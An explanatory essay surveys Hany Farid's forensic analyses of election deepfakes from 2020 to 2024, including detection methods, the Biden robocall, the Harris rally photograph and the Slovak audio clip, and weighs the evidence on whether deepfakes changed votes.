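# Hany Farid on election deepfakes, 2020–2024: forensic findings, effects on voters and proposed rules

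## Who Hany Farid is and what he expected before the 2020 election

Hany Farid (born 1966) is a computer scientist who specialises in digital forensics, which involves examining recordings and images to find out whether they were fabricated or altered. He taught at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire from 1999 to 2019 and at the University of California, Berkeley from 2019 to 2026, then returned to Dartmouth, where he is a professor of computer science. While he was at Berkeley, AI systems became able to produce convincing pictures, voices and videos of politicians, and news organisations asked him to examine suspected fakes. He also had views on questions that forensic tests cannot settle, such as how fakes would affect elections and which rules should bind the companies that make and spread them.

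When Farid started at Dartmouth, people mostly doctored photographs by hand, in programs like Photoshop, and he looked for the subtle traces the editing left. Federal investigators and courts adopted his methods, according to Dartmouth's *Hany Farid Awarded McGuire Prize for Digital Forensics Work* (2026). He developed his best-known tool, PhotoDNA, with Microsoft, and internet companies use it to find copies of known images of child sexual abuse.

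News organizations later asked Farid to authenticate pictures too. In *The deepfake detective* (2020), an episode of the podcast Should This Exist?, he recalled that the Associated Press, Reuters and the New York Times would send him pictures of major events where they had no reporter of their own. The work was like his court work, except that he had weeks or months for a court case and almost no time for a viral video.

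An older case shows that forensic evidence doesn't always persuade doubters. Lee Harvey Oswald, the man accused of shooting President Kennedy, said that a famous photograph of him holding a rifle was fake, and conspiracy theorists agreed for decades. Farid rebuilt the scene in three dimensions and found the lighting, the shadows and Oswald's balance all consistent with a genuine photograph. He expected people to be pleased, but the theorists decided that he was part of the plot, as he told the former prosecutor Preet Bharara in CAFE's *Misinformation Apocalypse*, a March 2020 podcast interview.

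Farid also has business interests in the subject. Truepic, a company whose apps verify photographs when someone takes them, bought his start-up Fourandsix Technologies in 2018, and by early 2019 he was advising Truepic. In 2022 he co-founded GetReal Security, which detects deepfakes for organisations; The Cairo Review's *Hany Farid* lists him as its chief science officer. In 2023 he became a paid adviser to the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes provenance data (information attached to a file that records its origin and edits). In the Bharara interview he acknowledged a grant from Facebook to help the company with misinformation, and he also criticised Facebook very harshly.

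These ties are a weak reason to doubt a finding about a shadow or a soundtrack, which another examiner can check. They are a better reason for care with his forecasts, since alarm about deepfakes is good for firms that sell detection. (GetReal, at least, did not yet exist when he made the forecasts about 2020.)

### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and the liar's dividend

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video that a machine-learning system has made or altered. The name comes from a Reddit user who put women's faces into pornography, and in early 2020 Farid said most deepfakes were still pornography of this kind. The standard political example is a 2018 video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. The comedian Jordan Peele supplied the voice, and software regenerated Obama's mouth to match it. Forensic researchers call this a lip-sync deepfake.

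Some writers, including the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) in *Deep Fakes*, use the word more loosely for the full range of very realistic digital falsification, whatever the method. The narrower sense suits Farid's argument better because he was worried about automation. People have faked photographs since the invention of photography, but it used to take skill. Now someone could download code and tell it whose face to put where.

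A cheapfake is real footage made misleading by ordinary editing, such as cropping, trimming or slowing it down, without AI. In May 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, went viral because someone had slowed her speech until she sounded drunk. Farid called it a "shallow fake", and others say "dumbfake", but both terms mean the same as "cheapfake".

The liar's dividend is Chesney and Citron's term for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when convincing fakes exist. Farid's favourite example was the *Access Hollywood* tape, on which Trump makes crude remarks about women. Trump apologised when the tape came out during his first presidential campaign, but by 2017, according to Farid, he was suggesting that the audio was fake. This tactic works even if nobody has made a deepfake, as long as the public knows that someone could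 have. Farid said in March 2020 that people wrote to him every week, and sometimes every day, to insist that some image or video of them was fake.

### Detectors for the candidates

In 2019 Farid and a graduate student, Shruti Agarwal, were building deepfake detectors for individual politicians. Each detector compared a suspect video with a person-specific model, a statistical description of how that politician moves and speaks. In June, CNN's *The fight to stay ahead of deepfake videos* reported work on Trump and the Democratic candidates Joe Biden, Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders. The published paper, *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2019), covers Trump, Warren, Sanders, Obama and Hillary Clinton, but not Biden, who went on to win the 2020 election.

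To test the detectors, the team needed fakes of these particular politicians. Colleagues at the University of Southern California made them from footage of impersonators, including the *Saturday Night Live* performers Alec Baldwin (as Trump) and Kate McKinnon (as Warren). They trained a face-swapping program on about 5,000 images of each politician, then used it to lay the politician's face over the impersonator's. Professional impersonators were a sensible choice for the test because they had already worked hard to copy the politicians' mannerisms.

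The test was also small. Agarwal and colleagues had about twelve and a half hours of usable genuine footage of Obama and a little over two hours of Warren. Their face-swapped footage ran to about two and a half minutes for Warren and about four for Sanders. The only lip-sync deepfakes in the test set were of Obama, so the paper tested only face-swaps for the people running in 2020, although Farid considered it relatively easy to make a video of a candidate appearing to speak ten seconds of invented words.

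Farid told CNN that the tool caught 95% of deepfakes of the people it covered and correctly passed about 95% of genuine videos. He hoped for 99% within six months. At 95%, most of the tool's alarms would be false if fakes were rare. If journalists checked 1,000 clips and 20 were fake, it would flag 19 of the fakes and 49 genuine clips. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fakes. When the models wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine material, they caught at most 86% of the face-swaps, with the highest rate for Warren.

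Siwei Lyu, a former student of Farid's who supplied some of the test fakes, doubted that the approach could protect people who have less footage online than politicians do. He also knew that detection methods tend not to last long. In 2018 he had found that people in deepfakes blinked oddly, and less than a month later someone produced a deepfake with realistic blinking.

Farid expected the same treatment, so he planned to publish papers on the method but keep the code and data to himself, an approach he called semi-transparency. He said he aimed to take sophisticated fakery out of the hands of amateurs, but had no hope of ending it. By July 2026, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), he was saying that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created.

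Farid meant the detectors for reporters. In June 2019 he hoped to open a website that December where journalists could check a video before they wrote about it. In the Should This Exist? interview, recorded in early 2020, he said that only vetted journalists would have access, not the public. A journalist would upload a clip, say of Trump, and the system would compare it with the Trump model and return a likelihood that the clip was authentic. He was still describing the site in the future tense, though the December target had passed.

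It is unclear whether the site ever opened, and there seems to be no public announcement of a launch. Microsoft released its own tool before the vote. The Washington Times (2020) reported in September that the company would offer its Video Authenticator to campaigns and journalists, and that the New York Times, the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC were helping to test it.

### The last-minute fake

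Farid's best-known warning of this period was that somebody could release a fake video of a candidate 24 or 48 hours before the election, and that it could go viral and change votes before anyone could establish that it was fake. He called this the nightmare situation for democracies. Chesney and Citron had already described much the same scenario, with a fake released the day before a vote.

He gave the warning at least twice. One version is in the Bharara interview, which dates from 2 March 2020. In the other, on an episode of Should This Exist?, he said outright that such a video could swing an election. That episode came out on 14 October 2020, about three weeks before election day, but the host says they recorded it before the pandemic, so he wasn't commenting on the campaign's final stretch.

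To show that the danger was serious, Farid pointed out that about 80,000 votes in three states had decided the 2016 election, and he supposed that a good fake might move hundreds of thousands. His scenario depends on a video changing that many minds in two days. The narrow 2016 margin shows how few votes a forger would need, but it isn't evidence that a video could change them, and Farid offered no evidence for his guess.

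Farid had stronger evidence that someone could make the video. The core code was free to download, and a person with some skill could produce a fairly compelling fake in about a week, using a computer rented for a couple of thousand dollars a month. His own laboratory had made videos of politicians saying things they never said. He could imagine a campaign, as well as a foreign agent, making a fake and paying Facebook to show it to selected voters in Ohio, Florida, Pennsylvania and Michigan.

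He was less sure about the year. He told Bharara that most people in the field expected such a video eventually, if not in 2020, and that the exact date didn't matter because the liar's dividend was already doing damage.

Dupuy and Ortutay (2019), in *Deepfake videos pose a threat, but ‘dumbfakes’ may be worse*, correctly argued more than a year before the vote that simple edits could be a bigger problem than deepfakes in 2020. In October 2020 NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* identified one notable case, a video altered to show Biden sticking out his tongue, which Trump had tweeted. VentureBeat's *Deepfakes may not have upended the 2020 U.S. election* found few instances in other countries either. One was a video in which Belgium's prime minister appeared to link the COVID-19 pandemic to the destruction of nature, but most political deepfakes so far had been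 satire. Schick (2023) wrote in *Don’t Underestimate the Cheapfake* that cheapfakes, meanwhile, had "a banner year".

Farid compared a deepfake to a bazooka and a spliced video to a slingshot, and said "it turns out the slingshot works". Matt Turek, who ran a Pentagon research office on manipulated media, put more emphasis on how hard deepfakes were to make. He told NPR that no app yet existed that would turn a script into a finished deepfake of a chosen person. The two explanations are compatible, but Turek's suggests that deepfakes should spread as the tools improve, while Farid's suggests that better tools might not change much. David Doermann of the University at Buffalo added that journalists would quickly expose a fake of a presidential candidate, and that local races were more vulnerable.

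The 2020 election didn't test the warning about the final 48 hours, because nobody is known to have tried a last-minute deepfake. But the campaign does count against the idea that deepfakes would become a routine weapon as soon as they were possible.

### Is it fake, and did it change votes?

The Pelosi video shows how different these two questions are. On the first, Farid was completely certain, which he says almost never happens in his work. The broadcaster C-SPAN had the original recording, so anyone could compare the two and see that somebody had slowed the video down. The media argued about it for four days anyway, and Farid was still getting hate mail over it the following spring.

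Answering the second question requires knowing how many people saw the video and believed it, and whether any of them voted differently because of it. Researchers would need surveys or experiments, with a comparison group that never saw the fake, because none of this can be learned from the file.

The political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran an early experiment of this sort, whose results Nieman Lab reported in January 2021. It suggested that deepfakes would probably have been no better than simpler tricks at making people believe false things. This counts against the bazooka comparison, although a false belief about a politician doesn't necessarily change a person's vote.

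## How Farid tested suspect images, voices and videos

Forensic examiners look for features that genuine recordings always have and forgers struggle to reproduce. In a video of a well-known politician, Farid could compare the movements and voice with that person's habits. In a still image, he could check whether the shadows or the lines of a room were geometrically possible. He also used classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to distinguish real items from AI-generated ones.

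### Models of one person

In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, someone released a deepfake in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to admit defeat and surrender. It was crude, and Zelenskyy had warned people to expect one, but it spread across social media and appeared briefly on Ukrainian television. To catch later attempts, Farid and Matyáš Boháček, who was at a secondary school in Prague, built a model specific to Zelenskyy. *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) describes the model, which added gestures and the voice to the face and head movements used in the 2019 detectors for American candidates.

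They cut 506 minutes of genuine footage into overlapping ten-second segments. Software tracked 40 quantities through each segment: 20 for the face and head, 12 for the positions of the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 8 for the sound of the voice. They then calculated the correlation between every pair of quantities, a measure of how closely the two rise and fall together. Forty quantities make 780 pairs, so each segment became a list of 780 numbers.

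A viewer could notice some of the habits behind these numbers. Zelenskyy tends to gesture with his left arm and let his right arm hang, so his right elbow and right shoulder move together as he shifts from side to side. His smile turns up slightly on the right and down on the left.

A one-class classifier learned the usual pattern of the 780 numbers from genuine footage alone, and it flags any segment that falls too far outside that pattern. Training without fakes is an advantage because nobody knows what software the next forger will use. But the training requires at least eight hours of video of the person, so Siwei Lyu's doubt about protecting people with less footage applies here too.

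Boháček and Farid could choose how strict to make it. When they set it to pass 95% of genuine segments, it caught these shares of the deepfake segments:

| Measurements used | Lip-sync deepfakes made for the test | The March 2022 surrender video |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 19% | 90% |
| Gestures only | 15% | 31% |
| Voice only | 70% | 100% |
| Face and gestures | 96% | 100% |
| Face, gestures and voice | 100% | 100% |

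The full model still caught every fake segment when the researchers relaxed it to pass 99.9% of genuine ones. Analyzing the face alone works poorly on lip-sync deepfakes because most of the picture is real footage of the man. Presumably the combination works because the new words don't match the original gestures.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the test included only about three minutes of Zelenskyy deepfakes. The other two hours of "fakes" were videos of other people, including Angela Merkel and Vladimir Putin. These are a reasonable stand-in for face-swaps, which keep the movements of the person underneath, but that person might try to imitate Zelenskyy's movements, which Merkel was not doing.

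The genuine footage has a different problem, because its training and test sets contained near-copies of the same segments. The 506 minutes yielded 157,746 segments, which were split between the two sets at random. A new segment began about every 0.2 seconds and shared nearly all its footage with its neighbours. The pass rates are therefore weak evidence of how the model would treat a new speech in a new setting. Boháček and Farid's *Protecting President Zelenskyy Against Deep Fakes* (2022), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that mannerisms depend on context, and that a leader may be more formal in a public address than in an unscripted interview.

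The earlier version also shows why they bothered with a model of one man. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020, 2,116 teams competed to build a general detector, and the best entry judged only 65% of unseen videos correctly, where guessing would get 50%. On the surrender video it caught under 2% of the segments. (Boháček and Farid conceded that the comparison was not entirely fair, since their model had to know only Zelenskyy.)

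A specialist's opinion carries less weight when nobody has tested the file. In June 2022, European mayors held video calls with someone posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. The published paper mentions these calls as a deepfake. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* describes that label as unverified and contested, because the pranksters may have reused real clips.

### Lines, shadows and reflections

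Most suspect pictures don't come with eight hours of reference footage, but many show a floor, a ceiling or a shadow whose geometry can be checked. A camera maps a point at position (X, Y, Z), where Z is its distance in front of the camera, to (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the picture, where f is the focal length. If two rails run straight away from the camera, one metre below it and one metre to either side, their points land at (−f/Z, −f/Z) and (f/Z, −f/Z). As Z grows, both approach (0, 0), so the rails seem to meet there, at their vanishing point. Every other line in the scene that is parallel to the rails, such as the edge of a crate lined up with them, must also point towards it in the picture.

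To test a picture, an examiner marks edges that should be parallel in the real scene, extends them and checks whether they meet at one point. Any two lines will nearly always cross somewhere, so each set needs at least three edges. Hand-drawn lines never meet exactly, so Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, finds the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the lines, then considers how far they miss it. A small miss may come from careless marking or slight lens distortion, while a large one probably means that the scene is impossible. He gives no numerical cut-off, so the examiner must use some judgement.

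The same method works for shadows. A line from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads to the light, so all such lines must meet if there is only one light. Lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror must also meet at one point. Farid warns in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* that if the lines are nearly parallel, a very small error in marking them moves the crossing point a long way.

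Farid tested perspective and shadows in images from DALL·E 2, an early text-to-image system from OpenAI. In 25 pictures of kitchens, the lines of the floor tiles converged correctly to within a few pixels, but the counter tops did not share the tiles' vanishing point, as they should have. The shadows were wrong in all 25 pictures of cubes on a sunny pavement. The system produced consistent perspective within individual parts of a picture but not across them.

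In January 2024, images circulated of President Biden in military fatigues at what looked like a command centre. Farid listed three of them in his tracker of 2024 election deepfakes. VentureBeat (2024) reported that he judged them fake because the lines of the ceiling tiles had no consistent vanishing point and objects on the table were malformed. The ceiling is good evidence because tiles are laid in parallel rows, and anyone can repeat the test with the picture and a ruler.

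A video from the presidential campaign of Ron DeSantis, Trump's Republican rival, included images of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government's former chief medical adviser. Farid took a different approach to these images, pointing to a nonsensical White House logo, misshapen stars on the American flag and an ear that didn't match Trump's in several real photographs. The ear is the most interesting clue because a better generator would get the logo and the stars right in any picture, but getting the ear right would also require accurate detail about Trump's own ear.

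Farid wrote in 2022 that it might be only a matter of time before generators learned perspective, but they were slow to do so. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) found that classifiers looking only at geometry could reliably identify generated images, even ones chosen because they had fooled other detectors. Farid was still recommending the vanishing-point test in July 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025). That December, *ControlVP* (2025) reported that leading generators still struggled with vanishing points, but it also introduced a tool that lets users correct them. A broken vanishing point is strong evidence of a fake, but the absence of such errors was never strong evidence that a photograph is real, and it is getting weaker.

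### Classifiers and the Biden robocall

Because voices have no geometry of this kind, Farid's group at Berkeley trained classifiers to tell real voices from cloned ones. In *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), Barrington, Barua and colleagues compared three ways of describing a recording. The simplest used loudness and pauses. In one collection, pauses took up about 27% of the real recordings and 14% of the cloned ones. The second reduced thousands of standard acoustic measurements to 20. The third used the 192 numbers produced for each clip by a neural network built to recognise speakers.

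Farid and his colleagues scored each classifier by its equal error rate, which is the error rate when the classifier is set to miss the same percentage of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine clips. The neural-network version scored between 0% and about 4%. Classifiers based on pauses and loudness, which are easier to explain to a journalist or a jury, did little better than chance on some cloned voices.

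The training material included a clone of Biden's voice that the group had made with software from ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning company. About six months later, someone else did the same. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, voters got calls in which a voice like Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Swenson and Weissert (2024) report in *‘What a bunch of malarkey’* that Farid reviewed a recording and judged it a relatively low-quality AI fake, but they don't say which tests he ran. VentureBeat's account of his tracker mentions poor voice quality and an odd cadence.

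An expert called the fake "low quality", but Gail Huntley, a 73-year-old voter who received the call, immediately thought the voice was Biden's. She realised something was wrong only because the message made no sense, and even then she first assumed that someone had taken his real words out of context.

Automatic detectors disagreed about the call. Balasubramaniyan (2024) traced it to ElevenLabs in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, and PolitiFact reports that his company, Pindrop, put the likelihood at 99%. Bloomberg apparently tried two other detectors on the same audio. According to Biometric Update, Clarity's detector rated it 80% likely to be a deepfake, while ElevenLabs' own detector rated it unlikely to be one. If these reports are right, ElevenLabs' detector missed audio made with ElevenLabs' own generator. The computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian told PolitiFact,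 "You cannot rely on audio deepfake detectors today".

Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, settled the matter by telling NBC News that he had made the audio for Steve Kramer, a Democratic consultant who had worked for Biden's primary challenger Dean Phillips. He supplied text messages, call logs and payment records, according to NBC's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, and Kramer paid him $150, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake Biden robocalls*. By then, ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible, a person familiar with the matter told Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024). Kramer also admitted his part, telling the Associated Press in a story carried by Fortune (2024) that he had wanted to alert the country to the danger of AI in campaigns.

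### Why a flag is not a verdict

False alarms, a risk for the 2019 detectors, make up a larger share of flagged items as fakes get rarer. If 100 of 10,000 items are fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items will flag 95 fakes and 495 real items, so only about 16% of the flagged items will be fake.

Farid received items that somebody already had a reason to doubt, so they were not a random sample. If half of them were fake, the same detector's flags would be right 95% of the time. A detector that is useful to Farid can therefore do a lot of harm as a free website where people upload whatever they dislike.

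A second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first's. In the example, two independent detectors would both flag about 90 of the fakes and 25 of the real items, so 78% of the items flagged by both would be fake. But detectors with similar training tend to misclassify the same items, so adding more of them improves accuracy little. Corroboration from outside the file, such as a confession, another camera or the original recording, is important because it doesn't share the detectors' weaknesses.

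The 95% is also too high for material from the internet, because social media platforms compress uploads, which removes or hides the faint traces that many classifiers use. When Barrington and colleagues added noise to their recordings and re-encoded them, the equal error rate of their best method rose by about seven percentage points. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, found a larger drop in performance with video. Their detector was 96.6% accurate on deepfakes of the type it had trained on. Cutting the videos' bitrate (the amount of data per second) to three quarters of the original lowered accuracy to 71.6%, and cutting it to one quarter lowered accuracy to 66.2%. On an unfamiliar collection of deepfakes, the detector scored 48.3%, no better than chance.

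Retraining on examples of the difficult material brought accuracy back to about 95% or higher, but this helps only if the examiner already has examples of what the forger used. Image classifiers have the same limitation. In *Photo forensics for AI-generated faces*, Farid describes one that detects faces from an older type of generator by their unnaturally regular alignment, and says it will miss faces from newer systems such as Midjourney.

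People can also misuse detectors on purpose. In the August 2024 instalment of the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI*, Farid discussed a video that seemed to show ElevenLabs' detector identifying a phone call by Biden as a clone. Millions watched it before ElevenLabs confirmed that the user had never uploaded Biden's audio. He also described a screenshot, viewed over three million times, in which an online service wrongly labelled a picture of a Kamala Harris rally as AI-generated.

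### The Harris rally photograph

On 7 August 2024 Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, flew to a rally at Detroit's airport, and a campaign worker photographed the crowd beside her plane. Four days later Trump wrote that "there was nobody at the plane" and that she had made the crowd with AI. An NPR reporter said in a broadcast that WFDD carried that Farid had thought the picture a bit strange when he first saw it.

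Farid ran the image through two classifiers trained to detect AI-generated images, and neither found any sign of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump, railing about crowd sizes* noted that both came from his own company, GetReal. Doubters had pointed to distorted hands and to halos around people's heads. Farid told NPR, in a story on MPR News (2024), that the distorted hands came from a low-resolution copy, and he attributed the halos to the unusual lighting in the hangar.

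The most common complaint about the photo of Harris's crowd in Detroit was that the shiny plane did not reflect the people. Farid built a three-dimensional model of the plane, the crowd and the camera, according to FactCheck.org's *Harris Drew a Crowd in Detroit, But Detractors Spread Bogus Claim* (2024). In the model, even a large crowd appeared as just a thin sliver on the plane's curved belly. The only editing he suspected was to brightness and contrast, perhaps with some sharpening. He told Czopek (2024), in *Donald Trump is wrong*, that he had "no doubt that the photo is real".

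Two clean classifier results can't justify that much confidence. Farid himself warns in *From the darkroom to generative AI* that finding no traces of manipulation does not prove an image real, because nobody can tell a flawless fake from a real image. His confidence was reasonable because of the other evidence, some of which he cited.

Some of that evidence also came from detection software, though from tools independent of Farid's company. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University used his own software and found no sign of AI, according to The Journal's *AI-generated pictures used to falsely bolster accusations against Kamala Harris* (2024). Lead Stories' *Image Of Kamala Harris' August 8, 2024 Detroit Rally* (2024) reported the same result from a University at Buffalo tool.

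The campaign also gave journalists what it said was the original file. Its metadata, the technical details stored with a picture, recorded an iPhone 12 Pro Max at 6:28 p.m. on the day of the rally. CBS News' *Trump falsely claims Harris campaign used AI to fake crowd in Detroit* (2024) compared this file with the online version and found that somebody had brightened and cropped the online version. People can edit metadata, and the file came from the accused campaign, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

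Evidence from other cameras is much harder to dismiss. Photographers from Reuters, Getty and the Associated Press took similar pictures, television channels showed the crowd live, and a video journalist from the news agency AFP filmed it. McManagan (2024) points out in *US candidate Kamala Harris's rally crowd photos not altered with AI* that the close-up of the plane's engine, which some posts offered as proof of an empty airport, came from a news agency's photograph of the same event. All this disproves Trump's claim that nobody was there, even if classifiers are unreliable. It doesn't prove that no one retouched this particular file, but some of the people in it seem to appear in other pictures of the rally.

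### Old verdicts and newer fakes

In July 2026, Farid said that deepfakes were evading tools he had created and that he no longer trusted his own eyes, according to Here & Now. He had expected something like this, predicting in the earlier Zelenskyy study only that the combination of face and gestures would stay reliable for "at least a few years".

The admission doesn't undo his findings from 2020–2024 that certain media were fake. The ceiling in the fatigues images is still impossible, and Carpenter's account of the robocall doesn't depend on any detector. If an old tool misses a new fake, that also doesn't show that the tool failed on the fakes of its time.

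Farid's findings that an item showed no sign of AI deserve more caution, especially when, unlike the Harris photograph, the item has no second camera or witnesses to corroborate it. It would be sensible to retest old files that passed on a classifier result alone, since detectors may have improved. The fakes he exposed in these years were also mostly crude, and crude fakes are the most likely to attract suspicion and reach an examiner, so nobody knows how many better ones went unexamined.

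## What deepfakes did to elections

Farid launched a public tracker of election deepfakes in early 2024. He told VentureBeat at the time that it doesn't take much to swing an American national election, because a few thousand votes in the right counties of a few swing states can do it. In August he wrote that AI-generated misinformation would "definitely impact the 2024 election", though nobody knew by how much. This was his opening statement in a written debate with Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published as Farid and McIsaac (2024), *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*

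In December, after Trump had won, Farid told NPR that he didn't think AI fakes had changed the outcome of the election, though he did think they had affected people's thinking (Michigan Public, *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*). In his view, most of the images weren't clearly meant to deceive anyone, but they pushed a narrative, "and propaganda works".

These statements are consistent. The first, like his 2020 point about the 2016 margin, is only about how close American elections are. The second is a prediction of an effect on "the election", which could mean the result or only the campaign, and the third is that the result stayed the same. Almost nothing could have proved the August forecast wrong. Even McIsaac, who was arguing the other side, wrote that AI misinformation would have an impact.

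In 2020, Farid most feared a single fake in the last two days of a campaign. In December 2024, he said he had gone into the year more worried about "death by a thousand cuts". That ranking is hard to find in what he told VentureBeat, but he had already written about "a million cuts" in August, so he didn't invent it afterward to explain away a quiet election.

### The Slovak audio clip

Farid's main example of a deepfake that might have moved a national vote was in Slovakia. In his account, the pro-NATO candidate Michal Šimečka led by four points 48 hours before election day. Then a fake recording spread of Šimečka apparently planning to rig the vote, and he lost by five points to the pro-Moscow Robert Fico. Farid conceded that nobody could say how much of this nine-point swing the recording caused, and presented the case as a warning.

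He got some basic facts wrong. This was a parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, not a presidential election in October. Slovaks were choosing between parties, including Šimečka's Progressive Slovakia and Fico's Smer. He was right about the five-point loss. The Slovak Spectator reports 22.94% for Smer and 17.95% for Progressive Slovakia.

The four-point lead is the bigger problem, because it doesn't appear in the final polls. Seven firms polled voters in the last two weeks. Smer led in five polls, by between 0.5 and 9.3 points, and Progressive Slovakia led in two, by 0.3 points each time. TASR's *Election23* (2023) reported one of the closer polls, in which Focus put Smer on 18% and Progressive Slovakia on 16.6%. Smer's average lead was about two and a half points, but without the two firms that had it much further ahead than the rest, the average is close to a tie. The National Democratic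 Institute's *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* also described Fico as the apparent favourite before the vote. The gap between the polls and the result was therefore far smaller than nine points.

Suppose a poll of 1,000 people really had put Šimečka's party ahead by 22% to 18%. If two parties have shares p and q in a sample of n people, the standard error of the lead is √[(p + q − (p − q)²)/n]. Here that is √(0.3984/1,000), or about 2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 3.9 points either way, so the true lead could have been anywhere from almost zero to almost eight points. Sampling error alone would not explain a five-point loss. But other things can also make a result differ from a poll, including late decisions, uneven turnout and people who won't talk to pollsters, and we can't tell from the size of the gap which of them contributed.

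The exit polls are the best evidence that pollsters were missing Fico's voters. Focus approached 20,000 people just after they voted, when the recording had been circulating for two days, and put Progressive Slovakia ahead by 23.5% to 21.9%, The Slovak Spectator reported on election night. The lead was wrong by about 6.6 points, and voters changing their minds could not have caused the error because they had already voted. Dohnal (2023), in *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurate*, summarises an analysis by the newspaper Sme, which found that every firm had underestimated Smer, apparently because some of its anti-system voters refuse to speak to pollsters.

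The recording was not very convincing. The International Press Institute's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse* describes poor-quality, subtitled audio over a still picture of Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová. It surfaced on Telegram and reached tens of thousands of people through Facebook, with help from two pro-Kremlin politicians, Štefan Harabin and Peter Marček.

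Smer won by about 148,000 votes. If the recording worked only by switching voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, it would have had to switch about 74,000 of them to account for that margin. That seems implausible given the size of the clip's audience on Facebook, though nobody knows how many more people received it by email or on Telegram.

De Nadal and Jančárik's essay *Beyond the deepfake hype* (Harvard's Misinformation Review, 2024) offers other explanations for Fico's victory. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia for more than a decade. Nearly four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as their traditional Slavic brother, and the war in Ukraine had brought energy problems and many refugees. Only 18% trusted their government before the election. The Polish research centre OSW gives more credit to Smer, which had spent three years in opposition rebuilding its support and had made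 its rhetoric more radical.

De Nadal and Jančárik don't claim that the recording was harmless. It probably spread more easily because it came out during the two-day silence period before the vote, when Slovak media may not discuss election developments, and because more than half the population already believed false stories about election manipulation. But most of the people readiest to believe that Šimečka was rigging the election were presumably not going to vote for him.

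### What the collections of deepfakes contain

Farid's tracker consisted of individual analyses, including those of the robocall, the images of Biden in fatigues, and a video in which Ron DeSantis seemed to regret challenging Trump. Farid pointed to the video's crude mouth movements. He hoped to alert the press and the public, and to warn the makers of deepfakes that he was watching. The tracker can't show how common deepfakes were, because it depended on what Farid noticed and which suspected fakes people sent him.

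Other collections had clearer rules. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, analysed cases from elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) collected 231 deepfakes connected with the American election and posted between May and December 2024 for *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*.

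Two sources also give figures for how much debunked misinformation involved AI. The News Literacy Project (2024), an American education group, catalogued false claims about the presidential race, and Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Barely Impacted 2024 Elections Because They Aren’t Very Good, Research Finds* (2024) reports that 6% of them used AI. Meta's president of global affairs, Clegg (2024), gives the company's figure in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*.

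| Collection | How items got in | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Farid's tracker | Farid chose them and invited tips | Analyses of individual fakes |
| Knight First Amendment Institute | Every case on WIRED magazine's list of AI use in 2024 elections | 78 cases, 39 of them with no intent to deceive |
| Postiglione and colleagues | A database of political deepfakes, fact-checkers' reports and news alerts for the word "deepfake" | 231 items, 149 of them from six days in August |
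| News Literacy Project | Debunked claims about the presidential race | More than 1,000 items, 6% of them made with AI |
| Meta | Misinformation rated by its fact-checking partners during major elections | Under 1% was AI content about elections, politics or social topics |

Kapoor and Narayanan's 39 non-deceptive cases include a Californian candidate with laryngitis who typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read out. The category also includes chatbots that gave users wrong answers about elections, so not all of its cases were benign. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Somebody made one Indian cheapfake with only a few cuts, removing the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan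 conclude that the hard part of misinformation is distributing it, that AI doesn't make distribution cheaper, and that misinformation mostly succeeds with people who already agree with it.

This is a good argument against treating deepfakes as a new kind of weapon. It is a weaker answer to Farid's worry about automation, because a thousand items at a few hundred dollars each would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their deceptive category also leaves out some of the material Farid thought did damage in 2024, which was memes that didn't hide that they were artificial. They set the liar's dividend aside as a separate problem.

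Postiglione and colleagues found a burst of deepfakes in August, just before the Democratic convention. They suggest that people may release deepfakes ahead of big political events, but acknowledge that they found only a correlation. A new tool may be a simpler explanation. On 13 August, the day before the burst began, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gained an image generator with few restrictions on pictures of politicians. Gizmodo reports that user-written fact-checking notes on X typically mentioned deepfakes when new image generators came out, not around elections.

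Their data are also relevant to Farid's old warning about a last-minute fake. The researchers recorded no new deepfakes on more than half of the days in the study, and none in the week before the vote that targeted only Democrats or only Republicans.

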